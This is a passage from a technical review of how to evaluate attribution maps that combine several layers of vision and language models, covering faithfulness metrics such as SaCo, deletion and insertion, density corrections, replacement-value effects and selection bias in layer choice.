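This test doesn't remove any part of an image, and a path doesn't assign scores to pixels. High agreement means the clusters carry enough information to predict the answer, but it doesn't show that the network used the features people see in them. An explanation could do well on this measure and badly on a deletion score, or the reverse.

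The 71% agreement is also due more to clustering than to the final layer itself. The final layer of a classifier produces the class scores, and the highest score is the prediction, so the layer's full activations would give 100% agreement. Reducing them to one of five clusters loses some of that information, and the intermediate layers help recover it. Doubling the number of clusters in the final layer raised agreement from 81% to 88%, not much less than the 10-point gain from adding all the intermediate layers.

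A fair single-layer baseline would give the final layer as many clusters as there are possible full paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler count these paths, by multiplying the number of clusters in each layer, because more paths make an explanation harder for people to follow. Adding three intermediate layers with five clusters each to a five-cluster final layer, for example, would raise the number of possible paths from 5 to 625. The surrogate with the full path therefore uses a far more detailed description, which could explain its advantage even if no intermediate layer held anything special.

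The result does support using several layers when the purpose is to follow an image through the network. Two paths can differ in earlier layers and end in the same final cluster, as with two groups of blond portraits that differed mainly in background colour. The final layer's clusters can't show such a difference.

### Noisy layers in language models

The midpoint rule may not carry over to text models, which Mehri and colleagues leave to future work. SkipPLUS would discard the first layer, but that layer had the most faithful attention in Abnar and Zuidema's small language model. In much larger models, however, Liu and colleagues located evidence well using the later half of the layers. Which layers are noisy seems to depend on the model and on what the attribution is meant to find.

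A method can also respond to noise without dropping layers. The multi-layer attention consistency score (MACS), a 2025 method for language models that generate text, favours tokens that attract strong attention consistently across layers. Suppose one token receives attention of 0.3 in each of four layers, and another receives 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. A sum ranks the second token higher, with 1.3 against 1.2. A product, which is one simple way to reward consistency, ranks the first token higher, with 0.0081 against 0.0007, despite the second token's 0.9 in one layer.

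Like averaging, a consistency score can't remove an error that all the layers share. A token that attracts attention everywhere for reasons unrelated to the answer, like the punctuation in BERT's later layers, will look consistent. The score can also underrate a token that matters at only one layer, for example because the model retrieves a fact there and doesn't need the token afterwards. The right test would compare the score with the best single layer's attention by removing tokens from the same texts.

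### What beat what

The table compares each combination of layers with its single-layer baseline. A weak baseline is a default or arbitrary layer, and a strong one is the best layer in a sweep.

| Study and measure | Combination | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Englebert and colleagues, VGG16, insertion minus deletion | Poly-CAM, five layers: 0.46 | Last layer, also the best of five: 0.42 (strong) | Combination ahead by 0.04 |
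| Englebert and colleagues, ResNet50, same measure | Poly-CAM, five layers: 0.39 | Last layer: 0.33 (weak) | Combination ahead by 0.06 |
| The same | Poly-CAM, five layers: 0.39 | Fourth layer, the best of five: 0.39 (strong) | Tie |
| Abnar and Zuidema, small language model, correlation with blank-out | Rollout, six layers: 0.71 | Last layer: 0.29 (weak) | Combination far ahead |
| The same | Rollout, six layers: 0.71 | First layer, the best of six: 0.69 (strong) | Nearly equal |
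| Mehri and colleagues, three vision transformers, deletion and insertion | DecompX summed over the second half | DecompX from the input (weak) | Combination clearly ahead |
| Mehri and colleagues, same models and measures | Grad-CAM summed over all layers or the second half | Grad-CAM without summation (weak) | No gain from combining |
| Ali and colleagues, five datasets, faithfulness correlation | FocusViT, later layers chosen on validation data | Rollout over all layers (a different method) | FocusViT ahead on all five; effect of skipping unknown |
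| Kroeger and Bindschaedler, hair colour, surrogate agreement | Full path: 81% | Final layer, five clusters: 71% (weak) | Combination ahead, with a more detailed description |

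## When the metric favours one choice

Whether one layer or several wins a comparison sometimes depends on the metric, as with Poly-CAM and the fourth layer of ResNet50. Metrics also depend on properties of a map that have little to do with faithfulness, such as how many high scores it contains or how fine its grid is. Combining layers changes these properties, so a metric can favour one layer or the combination even when both are equally faithful.

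### Removing one group of pixels at a time

A deletion test removes pixels cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked. By the middle of the ranking, the prediction has often collapsed, so the order of the remaining pixels hardly affects the test result. The test also ignores the size of the salience scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) designed the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo) to avoid both problems.

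They sort the pixels by score, divide them into K groups of equal size, and add up the scores in each group to get s(Gᵢ), with G₁ as the highest-scored group. They then replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leave all the other groups in place, and record the drop dᵢ in the probability of the predicted class. For each pair of groups, the higher-scored one should cause at least as large a drop. If it does, the difference between the two groups' scores counts for the map, and otherwise it counts against it:

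F = Σ σᵢⱼ · (s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)) / Σ (s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)), over all pairs i < j

Here σᵢⱼ is +1 if dᵢ ≥ dⱼ and −1 if not, so F lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose that removing three groups separately lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. A map that gives the groups scores of 6, 3 and 1 has the second and third in the wrong order. The differences between pairs of scores are 3, 5 and 2, and only the last counts against the map, so F = (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A second map with scores of 7, 2 and 1 makes the same mistake by a smaller margin, and its F is (5 + 6 − 1) / 12 = 0.83. If both maps also rank the pixels within each group in the same order, they get identical deletion scores.

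Multiplying all of a map's scores by a constant leaves F unchanged, but changing the relative gaps between the scores changes F. A combination rule that sums ranks discards the size of the gaps within each layer, so it could do well on deletion and badly on SaCo.

SaCo can miss important regions that deletion detects. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the prediction "dog", covering one of them barely changes the model's confidence. SaCo would then count both dogs as unimportant and give a lower score to a map that highlights them. Cumulative deletion would measure the drop in confidence once both dogs were covered.

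### Random scores as a test of the metric

Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with four older metrics, using ten attribution methods, three vision transformers and three image datasets. Three of the older metrics remove the highest-scored pixels first and track accuracy, probability or log-odds. The fourth removes the lowest-scored pixels first. Wu and colleagues call it comprehensiveness, but DeYoung and colleagues use that name for a score that removes the highest-scored parts. SaCo's rank correlation with the older metrics was between 0.18 and 0.22, while the older metrics correlated with each other at 0.48 on average.

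A low correlation shows that SaCo measures something different, not that it is better. Wu and colleagues computed these correlations from scores on single images, so noise may also have lowered them.

The test with random scores is more informative. Random scores have an expected SaCo of zero because about half of the pairs are correct by chance. In the experiments they scored near zero, while most real methods scored above it. On the older metrics, random scores did about as well as the published methods and beat some of them, including Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted product.

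One of their example images suggests why. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by that product, by raw attention or at random. Removing more pixels made little further difference, so all three maps got high scores. The model had apparently stopped recognising the image, whichever pixels were missing.

The order of removal mattered too. Integrated Gradients was the best method on the three metrics that remove the highest-scored pixels first and the worst on the one that removes the lowest-scored first. In Englebert and colleagues' tests, it also did better on deletion than on insertion. This may be partly because maps made at the input are finer. Their high scores are often scattered over single pixels, and removing these damages the whole image. Removing the highest-scored pixels of a late-layer map takes out a few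 solid blocks and leaves the rest intact. A deletion test comparing the two would then partly measure how the removed pixels are arranged.

### Layers and gradients under SaCo

Wu and colleagues also used SaCo to separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of using gradients. They scored four kinds of attention map on ImageNet and averaged the results over the three models.

| | Last layer | All layers |
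|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Combining layers helped in both rows, but adding gradients helped about three times as much. The last layer with gradients also beat all layers combined without them, so gradients are the better improvement to make first.

The scores for all layers match those Wu and colleagues report for rollout and GenAtt, which both multiply matrices through the network. The table therefore has no results for sums or means. The single-layer baseline is again the last layer, so the advantage of 0.06 to 0.08 might disappear in a comparison with the best single layer.

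The size of the advantage also depends on K. With five groups, rollout scored barely higher than the last layer's attention, at 0.337 against 0.320. Its lead was larger with 10 groups (0.245 against 0.184) and with 20 (0.196 against 0.141). For two other methods, the ranking itself changed with K. Chefer and colleagues' product scored higher than AttCAT, another attention-based method, with five groups (0.568 against 0.318) but lower with 20 (0.291 against 0.362). A SaCo comparison should therefore include several values of K.

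### Dense maps keep more words

Language models allow a gentler kind of removal, which has its own bias. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, present both an attribution method and a correction to the metrics they tested it with. The method, also called Grad-ELLM, explains the next word that a model generates. In each layer, the score of token i is

Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · v_ic )

where λᵢ is the attention that the predicting position pays to the token, v_ic is entry c of the vector that the token passes on, and w_c is the gradient of the next word's score with respect to entry c of the attention layer's output. The method adds up these scores over a chosen number of layers. By default it also replaces the attention weights with similarities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives more tokens a sizeable score and makes the map denser.

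The metrics come from work by Zhao and Shan in 2024. They treat each attribution score as a probability between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, they keep each token's input vector with that probability and otherwise set it to zero. To test comprehensiveness, they remove it with that probability. They then measure the distance D between the model's distributions over the next word before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common. With D₀ for the distance when every input vector is zero,

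soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D(kept)) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D(removed) / D₀

Higher scores are better for both, whereas lower scores are better in DeYoung and colleagues' version of sufficiency. If blanking the text gives a distance of 0.8 and keeping the selected tokens gives 0.2, soft sufficiency is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75.

The expected number of kept words is the sum of the scores. If four words have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the test keeps 1.2 words on average. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, it keeps 3.3 words on average. Both maps rank the same word first, but the second leaves the model with almost three times as much text. The second map will therefore probably get the higher sufficiency score.

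To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π, for a text of m words

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.01 have an average of 0.39. If the target is 0.55, raising them to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.55. The words keep the same ranking. A computer finds α for each text by repeatedly halving an interval. A score of zero remains zero under any positive power, so a map with many zeros may need a small constant added first. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

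The table shows the effect for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb film reviews. DeepLIFT assigns credit for the difference between the output and a reference output based on differences in the activations. The raw and corrected scores are on different scales, so only the order within each row matters.

| | Last layer's attention | DeepLIFT | Random | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words kept on average | 17 | 20 | 80 | 62 |
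| Raw sufficiency | 0.052 | 0.087 | 0.132 | 0.138 |
| Corrected sufficiency | 0.603 | 0.574 | 0.551 | 0.590 |
| Raw comprehensiveness | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Corrected comprehensiveness | 0.433 | 0.404 | 0.412 | 0.437 |

Grad-ELLM beat the last layer's attention by a wide margin on raw sufficiency, but random scores did almost as well as Grad-ELLM. After the correction, the last layer's attention ranked first among the nine methods tested. The multi-layer method had appeared better on raw sufficiency because it kept more than three times as many words.

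Density explains the raw comprehensiveness scores less well. Random scoring removed even more words than Grad-ELLM, but its comprehensiveness was no better than DeepLIFT's. Grad-ELLM still led after the correction, but by only 0.004 over the last layer's attention.

Dense maps can also be at a disadvantage. When many words have similar scores, a little noise can swap the order of two of them, which changes the deletion and insertion results. Huang and Chan tested this by running Grad-ELLM with the original attention weights, which give a sparser map. On Llama, both results improved. The deletion score, which here measures how often removing words changes the answer (higher is better), rose from 0.269 to 0.284. The last layer's attention scored 0.276, so Grad-ELLM beat it on deletion only with the sparser map. On Mistral-7B, the change made little difference, and the last layer's attention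 did better than both versions of Grad-ELLM.

### Last-layer attention against Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan ran the corrected metrics on two datasets of film reviews, one of yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and two of open-ended text generation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness, at 0.919, and DeepLIFT was second-best at 0.887. On sufficiency, Grad-ELLM scored 0.487, behind DeepLIFT's 0.505. The last layer's attention is a more relevant baseline here than DeepLIFT because it is a single-layer attribution.

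| Model | Measure | Last layer's attention | Grad-ELLM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.919 | 0.779 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.427 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.377 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.510 |

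In all three models, Grad-ELLM scores better on comprehensiveness and the last layer's attention scores better on sufficiency. Huang and Chan suggest that Grad-ELLM covers the evidence broadly, while sparser methods pick out the few most important words more precisely. If so, the choice depends on whether the reader wants all the evidence or a short list. However, the two methods also differ in their use of gradients, so the number of layers may not explain the difference in scores. Huang and Chan also chose that number using these same metrics, which probably raises Grad-ELLM's scores.

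Grad-ELLM's lead in average comprehensiveness depends on BoolQ for both Llama models. On the smaller one, the BoolQ scores range from 1.56 to 2.40, while no method exceeds 0.82 on any other dataset. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking the entire text. The blank input probably produced an answer close to the original, which would make D₀ small and inflate the ratio. Without BoolQ, the average is 0.55 for both Grad-ELLM and DeepLIFT and 0.57 for the last layer's attention. The last layer's attention also leads on the larger Llama model without BoolQ, by 0.40 to 0.39. Grad-ELLM keeps its lead only on Mistral.

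The result also depends on whether the model recomputes attention after tokens are removed. A transformer redistributes its attention among the remaining tokens, so it may compute its output for the perturbed text differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises the same objection to insertion and deletion on images, which check the output but not whether the model still computes it in the original way. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version of the test that reused the attention weights from the full text for every perturbed one. On the smaller Llama model, the last layer's attention then beat Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness too, by 0.516 to 0.500. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM's lead grew to 0.664 against 0.609.

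### Unnatural inputs

All these tests rely on how the model responds to inputs with parts removed. When a classifier trained on whole photographs is given one that is half grey, its confidence may fall because the image is unlike its training data rather than because evidence is missing. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Hooker and colleagues that this effect can account for all of an attribution's apparent faithfulness. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) gives examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels led image classifiers to predict unrelated classes.

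The value that replaces removed inputs can determine which attribution scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting input i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input gives the best ranking. Adding random noise to input i changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, whatever the value of xᵢ, so the gradient alone gives the best ranking. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 0.1 and 1. Zeroing changes the output by 0.3 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the second should rank higher. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the first should rank higher.

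The effect is just as visible in deep networks. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images with ResNet50, using 11 ways of replacing pixels. The methods' deletion ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement. They didn't compare layers, but the same problem should arise when comparing them, because maps from different layers rank the same pixels differently.

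The insertion ranking was much more stable, but apparently for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, as measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so it favours maps that restore something recognisable in the first few steps. About 80% of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also prefers deletion, because the first pixels inserted affect the insertion score disproportionately.

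One response to the objection is to retrain the model on images with holes, so that holes are no longer unusual. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this approach to a method called ROAR. But the attribution explains the original model, not the retrained one, and testing 12 layers at five removal levels would take 60 retrainings. Later work showed that the shape of a hole can itself reveal the class. The method from that work, ROAD, skips the retraining and fills the hole with values estimated from the rest of the image.

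A generative model can fill the removed region with something more realistic, but Sarpong and Commey note that this second model needs its own validation. Picard and colleagues describe a case where this approach fails. A classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and a faithful map highlights the snow. When the test removes the snow, the generative model uses the surroundings to fill the region with new snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

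Their solution is to search for an image that sets the activations just before the network's final layer to zero, and use its pixels as the replacement. This replacement removed information with less distortion than the common ones did. But each network needs its own image, and the search may not find the best one.

Evaluations on text can avoid holes altogether. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) gave multilingual models the same sentence pairs in English and four other languages. They matched each English word with its translation and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of attribution scores. They argue that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs, and a translation is a natural input that the model can handle.

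Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.72 when each word's score was the length of its vector, and only 0.06 when the score was the average of the vector's entries. So the way a vector is turned into a score can matter more than the choice of layer.

A method can be consistent across languages, and so do well on the translation test, without reflecting the prediction at all. The size of one layer's activations, which doesn't depend on the output being explained, scored 0.70, the second-best result. A map that gave every noun a high score would probably do well too. The test can expose an unstable attribution, but Zaman and Belinkov's results suggest that it shouldn't be used to choose between two stable ones.

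### Checks before trusting a comparison

The easiest check is a random baseline, probably best made by shuffling each map's scores among its positions. This preserves the distribution of scores and the grid, so the shuffled copy is exactly as dense and as coarse as the original. The difference in metric value between a map and its shuffled copy measures whether the scores are in the right places. Comparing this difference for one layer and for the combination is fairer than comparing their raw metric values.

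Sometimes this check rules out a comparison. With Mistral on short sentences from film reviews, random scores had the best corrected comprehensiveness, at 0.466. Grad-ELLM had 0.431 and the last layer's attention had 0.336, so the difference between those two is not a sound basis for conclusions about layers. It also helps to look at each removal level separately. With Llama on the same dataset, most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above one half.

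The maps should also have equal density and resolution. For soft metrics, Huang and Chan's power correction corrects for density. For images, one can average every map down to the coarsest grid in the comparison and delete whole cells. A 14 × 14 map stretched over a 224 × 224 pixel image in hard-edged blocks gives all 256 pixels in each block the same score, so the test removes them in an arbitrary order. Deleting whole cells avoids this and ensures that the deleted regions have the same shape for every map. It also discards any real benefit of a finer map, so the full-resolution result is worth reporting too.

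A second metric is useful only if it can fail in a different way from the first. Deletion with probabilities and deletion with log-odds share most of their weaknesses. SaCo adds information to either because it removes groups separately and uses the size of the scores. Rao and colleagues' disconnected grids add more because they don't remove anything. Repeating the deletion test with a different replacement value takes little extra work and addresses the problem that Picard and colleagues found. Full agreement is unlikely because, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), the rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually differ. If one layer scores better on one metric and the combination scores better on another, neither has a general advantage, and the report of the comparison should give both results.

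The last check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and computes the attribution again. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the model learned. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes an influential study in which many gradient-based methods failed this test. The check is particularly useful for combinations that include early layers, because their maps may mostly trace edges in the photograph, which even an untrained network can detect.

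Randomising one layer at a time also shows which part of the network a map depends on. Randomising layer 4 or any later layer can't change raw attention at layer 3, but it should change a gradient-based attribution there. Passing the test proves little on its own, because random scores redrawn for each run would also change completely and pass.

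## Selecting a layer without inflating the reported score

Even a sound metric gives a noisy score, because it averages over a limited number of examples. The top score in a layer sweep therefore reflects both the quality of that layer and chance variation in those examples. Selection bias is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates the chosen option's true score. Choosing the best single layer introduces this bias, and so does choosing a combination's layers, weights or cut-off by looking at the results.

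### The size of the bias

Suppose a network has 12 layers, and the attribution from every layer has the same true score, 0.60, on a metric where higher is better. The true score is the average over an unlimited supply of examples. An engineer measures each layer on 100 examples, and the scores of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.20. Each layer's average then has a standard error of 0.20/√100 = 0.02, so the measured score of layer l is

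mₗ = 0.60 + 0.02 · zₗ

where zₗ is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 12 has an expected value of 1.63. The engineer should expect her best layer to read 0.60 + 0.02 × 1.63 = 0.633, although no layer is better than any other.

In practice the errors are correlated, because she scores every layer on the same examples and an easy example tends to raise all the scores. With a correlation of r, each error splits into a part that all layers share and a part of its own:

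zₗ = √r · u + √(1 − r) · eₗ

The shared part u is the same for every layer, so it can't affect which layer comes first, and it averages zero. Only the second part produces bias:

expected bias = standard error · √(1 − r) · expected maximum of k independent errors

With r = 0.75, the square root is 0.5. The bias halves to 0.016, and the best layer should read about 0.616.

Suppose the engineer also tests one combination that she fixed in advance, with a true score of 0.62. Because she didn't search for it, its expected measured score is also 0.62. In the independent case, the combination scores 0.013 lower than the best layer on average, although it is really 0.02 better. If its own error is also independent, it would score higher than the best layer in only about 29% of such studies. With a correlation of 0.75 among the layers, the combination does score higher on average, but by only 0.004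 instead of 0.02.

The bias favours combinations when the researcher searches over them and compares the best-scoring one with a default layer. It also grows with the number of options, as the next table shows for the same example.

| Options searched | Number | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer or combination fixed in advance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five depths | 5 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
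| Single layers | 12 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Unbroken ranges of layers | 78 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| All subsets of 12 layers | 4,095 | 0.072 | 0.036 |

The last two rows probably overstate the problem, because subsets that share most of their layers produce similar maps with similar errors. Even so, searching over subsets could easily produce an apparent gain as large as those in the direct comparisons, where Poly-CAM beat the best single layer by at most 0.04.

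The bias is smaller when the layers' true scores differ. If one layer's true score is 0.70 and the others' is 0.60, that layer is selected almost every time and its measured score is nearly unbiased. More examples also reduce the bias, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many. When the true scores are tied, selecting the layer that happened to score highest inflates the reported score and distorts any comparison that relies on it, but doesn't make the explanation worse.

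### Choosing and reporting on the same examples

In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) identified their best layers with the same test they used to report results. Their method, Decoded Grad-CAM, explains text classifiers that use a 12-layer version of RoBERTa. It is another way to trace the credit of mixed positions back to tokens.

The method starts with gradient times activation at a chosen layer, which gives each position a credit. (Despite the name, it doesn't average gradients as the original Grad-CAM does.) It then applies RoBERTa's output head from pre-training to the vector at each position. Hou and Castanon keep only the head's probabilities for tokens that occur in the text, and use them as weights:

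s(i) = ReLU( Σⱼ D(i, j) · cⱼ )

Here cⱼ is the credit of position j, and D(i, j) is the head's probability for token i at that position. For example, two positions might have credits of 0.9 and 0.1. At position 1 the head gives tokens 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and at position 2 it gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Token 1 then scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and token 2 scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. Some credit is lost because the remaining probability goes to words that aren't in the text.

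Hou and Castanon conjecture that the head can also decode earlier layers because all layers use the same vector space. But a high probability for a token means only that the vector resembles those the head maps to that token. This resemblance may not reflect how much the token contributed to the vector.

Their main test is a pair of games. The Revealing Game starts from a fully masked text and uncovers the highest-scored tokens first, while the Hiding Game masks the highest-scored tokens first. Both measure the classifier's accuracy as tokens are revealed or hidden and report the area under the curve, so they are versions of insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better). The table gives results for SST-2 and for AG News, a set of news items on four topics. Occlusion here hides a few neighbouring tokens at a time. Shapley sampling adds tokens to a blank text in random order and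 averages the effect of each.

| Explanation | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at the input | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded, layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 | | |
| Decoded, layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Decoded, layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | | |
| Decoded, layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Decoded, layer 9 | | | 0.879 | 0.774 |
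| Integrated Gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Occlusion | | | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| Shapley sampling | | | 0.905 | 0.567 |
| Random | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

The gaps arise because Hou and Castanon tabulate only the best layers for each dataset, though they plot curves for all the layers in an appendix. They stress that they didn't optimise directly for either metric, which is true of the attribution formula but not of the layer.

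On SST-2, the lead over Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on picking the best layer. Layer 7 scores highest on the Revealing Game, at 0.867, but layer 6 still scores 0.854, against 0.804 for Integrated Gradients. Even layer 5, the weakest of the four in the table, is ahead. The selection bias should also be smaller than layer 7's lead. Each example's score is an average of right and wrong answers, so it lies between 0 and 1. With a mean of 0.867, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.867 × 0.133) = 0.34, which gives a standard error of at most 0.012 for the 872 examples. Choosing among 12 layers should then add no more than about 0.02 to the score, compared with a lead of 0.063.

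Another problem with SST-2 is that Integrated Gradients ran on a larger version of RoBERTa, so the methods explained different models. Grad-CAM at the input is the better baseline because it ran on the same model as the decoded versions. It scored 0.797, so the conclusion also holds against this baseline.

The AG News result depends much more on the layer. The four best methods on the Revealing Game are Shapley sampling, Integrated Gradients, decoded layer 6 and occlusion, and their scores differ by at most 0.011. Using layer 8 instead of layer 6 worsens the score by 0.028. The claim that Decoded Grad-CAM is competitive with the strongest methods on this dataset therefore holds for layer 6 but not for layers 8 and 9. On the Hiding Game, even layer 6 is well behind Shapley sampling.

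Chance is probably not the main reason why the layers differ on AG News. The test set has 7,600 examples, and the same calculation gives a bias of at most about 0.006. That is enough to cast doubt on layer 6's lead of 0.001 over occlusion, but not to explain a drop of 0.028. The larger problem is that a user with a new dataset doesn't know which layer to choose. Layer 7, which scored best on SST-2, isn't among the three layers in the table for AG News.

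An appendix repeats the experiment with plain gradients instead of Grad-CAM. On AG News, the gradients scored 0.883 at the input, 0.866 at layer 5, 0.891 at layer 6 and 0.847 at layer 7. Decoding helped at layer 6, but a user who chose layer 5 or 7 would have done better at the input.

Choosing a layer with the games also requires labelled examples, because the games measure accuracy. The method itself doesn't need labels, which Hou and Castanon present as an advantage. Scoring agreement with the model's own prediction on the full text would avoid the need for labels.

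Their second metric gives cleaner evidence about the chosen layers because they didn't use it to choose them. They ranked the most important tokens for each class and counted how many two classes shared. The top 50 tokens for World and Sports news had none in common with layer 6, but 20 with Shapley sampling, including "Reuters" and "yesterday". However, this metric is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, since a classifier might really use such words for both classes.

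### A search over depths for one method only

Huang and Chan chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM by trying 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for each dataset and model. They scored each number with the protocol of the main experiments and used the best one in the reported results. The two smaller models have 32 layers, so their candidates ranged from a single layer to all of them. The best number was often below the maximum, which they attribute to noise from layers that matter less to the task.

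Five options produce less bias than 12, but Grad-ELLM's lead on Mistral is also very small, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.520 against 0.517 for DeepLIFT. Suppose the scores of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the earlier calculation, and the errors of the five depths correlate at 0.75. With the 2,000 examples in the IMDb sample, the standard error is 0.0045 and the expected bias is 0.0045 × 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.0026, which is most of the 0.003 lead.

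Averaging over five datasets doesn't remove this bias. Random errors partly cancel in the average, but the separate search on each dataset inflates its score, so the average is inflated by about as much as the individual scores. On the smaller Llama model, the lead is ten times larger. Selection bias is unlikely to explain that lead, although the lead depends on the odd BoolQ scores.

The comparisons that Grad-ELLM lost are easier to interpret. It trailed the best method on average sufficiency for both models, even though it was the only method whose layer was selected from five depths, and it would probably have trailed by more without that search.

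The search also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage unrelated to noise, because Huang and Chan ran most of the other methods with a software library's default settings. Integrated Gradients, for example, might also have scored better at another layer or with another reference input. Splitting each dataset into a selection set and an evaluation set would remove the selection bias, but Grad-ELLM would still have been tuned more than the other methods.

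### Choosing on one set of images and reporting on another

Šula's thesis, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), separates selecting layers from reporting the score, as the FocusViT study did when it chose a starting layer on validation data. Šula tries to improve GenAtt, which multiplies gradient-weighted attention through all the layers, by adding a correction at some of them. The correction is based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector inside the model as a combination of a few active features from a very large set.

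For each patch of the image, the correction multiplies the strength of every active feature by its effect on the class score and adds up the products. It converts the sum to a multiplier above or below 1 and scales the attention the patch receives by that multiplier. The final product still includes all the layers, so the choice only determines where to apply the correction.

Šula made the selection in three stages, all on validation images (500 for most datasets). The first stage tested the correction at each layer from 2 to 10, the second tested three to five combinations of promising layers, and the third tested nine settings for the strength and range of the multiplier on the best combination. The thesis reports results for those fixed choices on separate test images, including 10,000 from ImageNet.

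The three metrics were SaCo, faithfulness correlation and pixel flipping (a form of deletion test). The table shows the improvement over GenAtt wherever the thesis gives both validation and test results for the same settings.

| Dataset and layers corrected | Metric | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, layers 5, 6 and 10 | SaCo | 40.0% | 34.8% |
| | Faithfulness correlation | 11.7% | 14.0% |
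| | Pixel flipping | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Chest X-rays, layers 2, 3 and 4 | SaCo | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| | Faithfulness correlation | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| | Pixel flipping | 10.9% | 10.8% |

Three of the six gains shrank on the test images and three grew, so the search seems to have introduced little bias overall. The largest drop, about five points on ImageNet, may partly be selection bias, but chance could also explain it. GenAtt's SaCo score on the 10,000 test images is 0.250, with an apparent standard error of 0.004. On 500 images the standard error would be about 0.018, or 7% of the score. The test column has no bias from the choice of layers, so readers don't have to estimate it.

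The test results also include a control in which Šula shuffled the link between the features and their directions in the model, then applied the correction at the same layers with the same settings. On images from gastrointestinal endoscopy, GenAtt scored 0.504 on SaCo, the shuffled correction 0.567 and the real one 0.656, so about two fifths of the gain there did not depend on what the features represent. On the other two datasets, the shuffled correction scored below GenAtt.

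The comparison that matters most for choosing between one layer and several is weaker, because Šula made it only on the validation images. Correcting several layers raised SaCo by 10% on chest X-rays, 31% on endoscopy and 40% on ImageNet, while correcting the single layer that the thesis names as best raised it by 4%, 16% and 24%. But the thesis also gives ranges for single layers that reach 16%, 31% and 40%. The named layers may have been best across all three metrics together, in which case some other single layer did at least as well on SaCo as the combination on every dataset. Running the best single layer on the test images would have settled this with little extra work.

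Another weakness is that Šula used Welch's t-test, which treats the scores of two methods as if they came from different images, although both methods explained the same images. On endoscopy, pixel flipping improved from 94.50 to 92.82, with a standard error of about 2.4 for each average, and the difference was not significant under this test. If the two methods' scores correlated at 0.95 across images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.76 instead of 3.4, and the improvement would be more than twice its standard error.

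### Choosing again for every input

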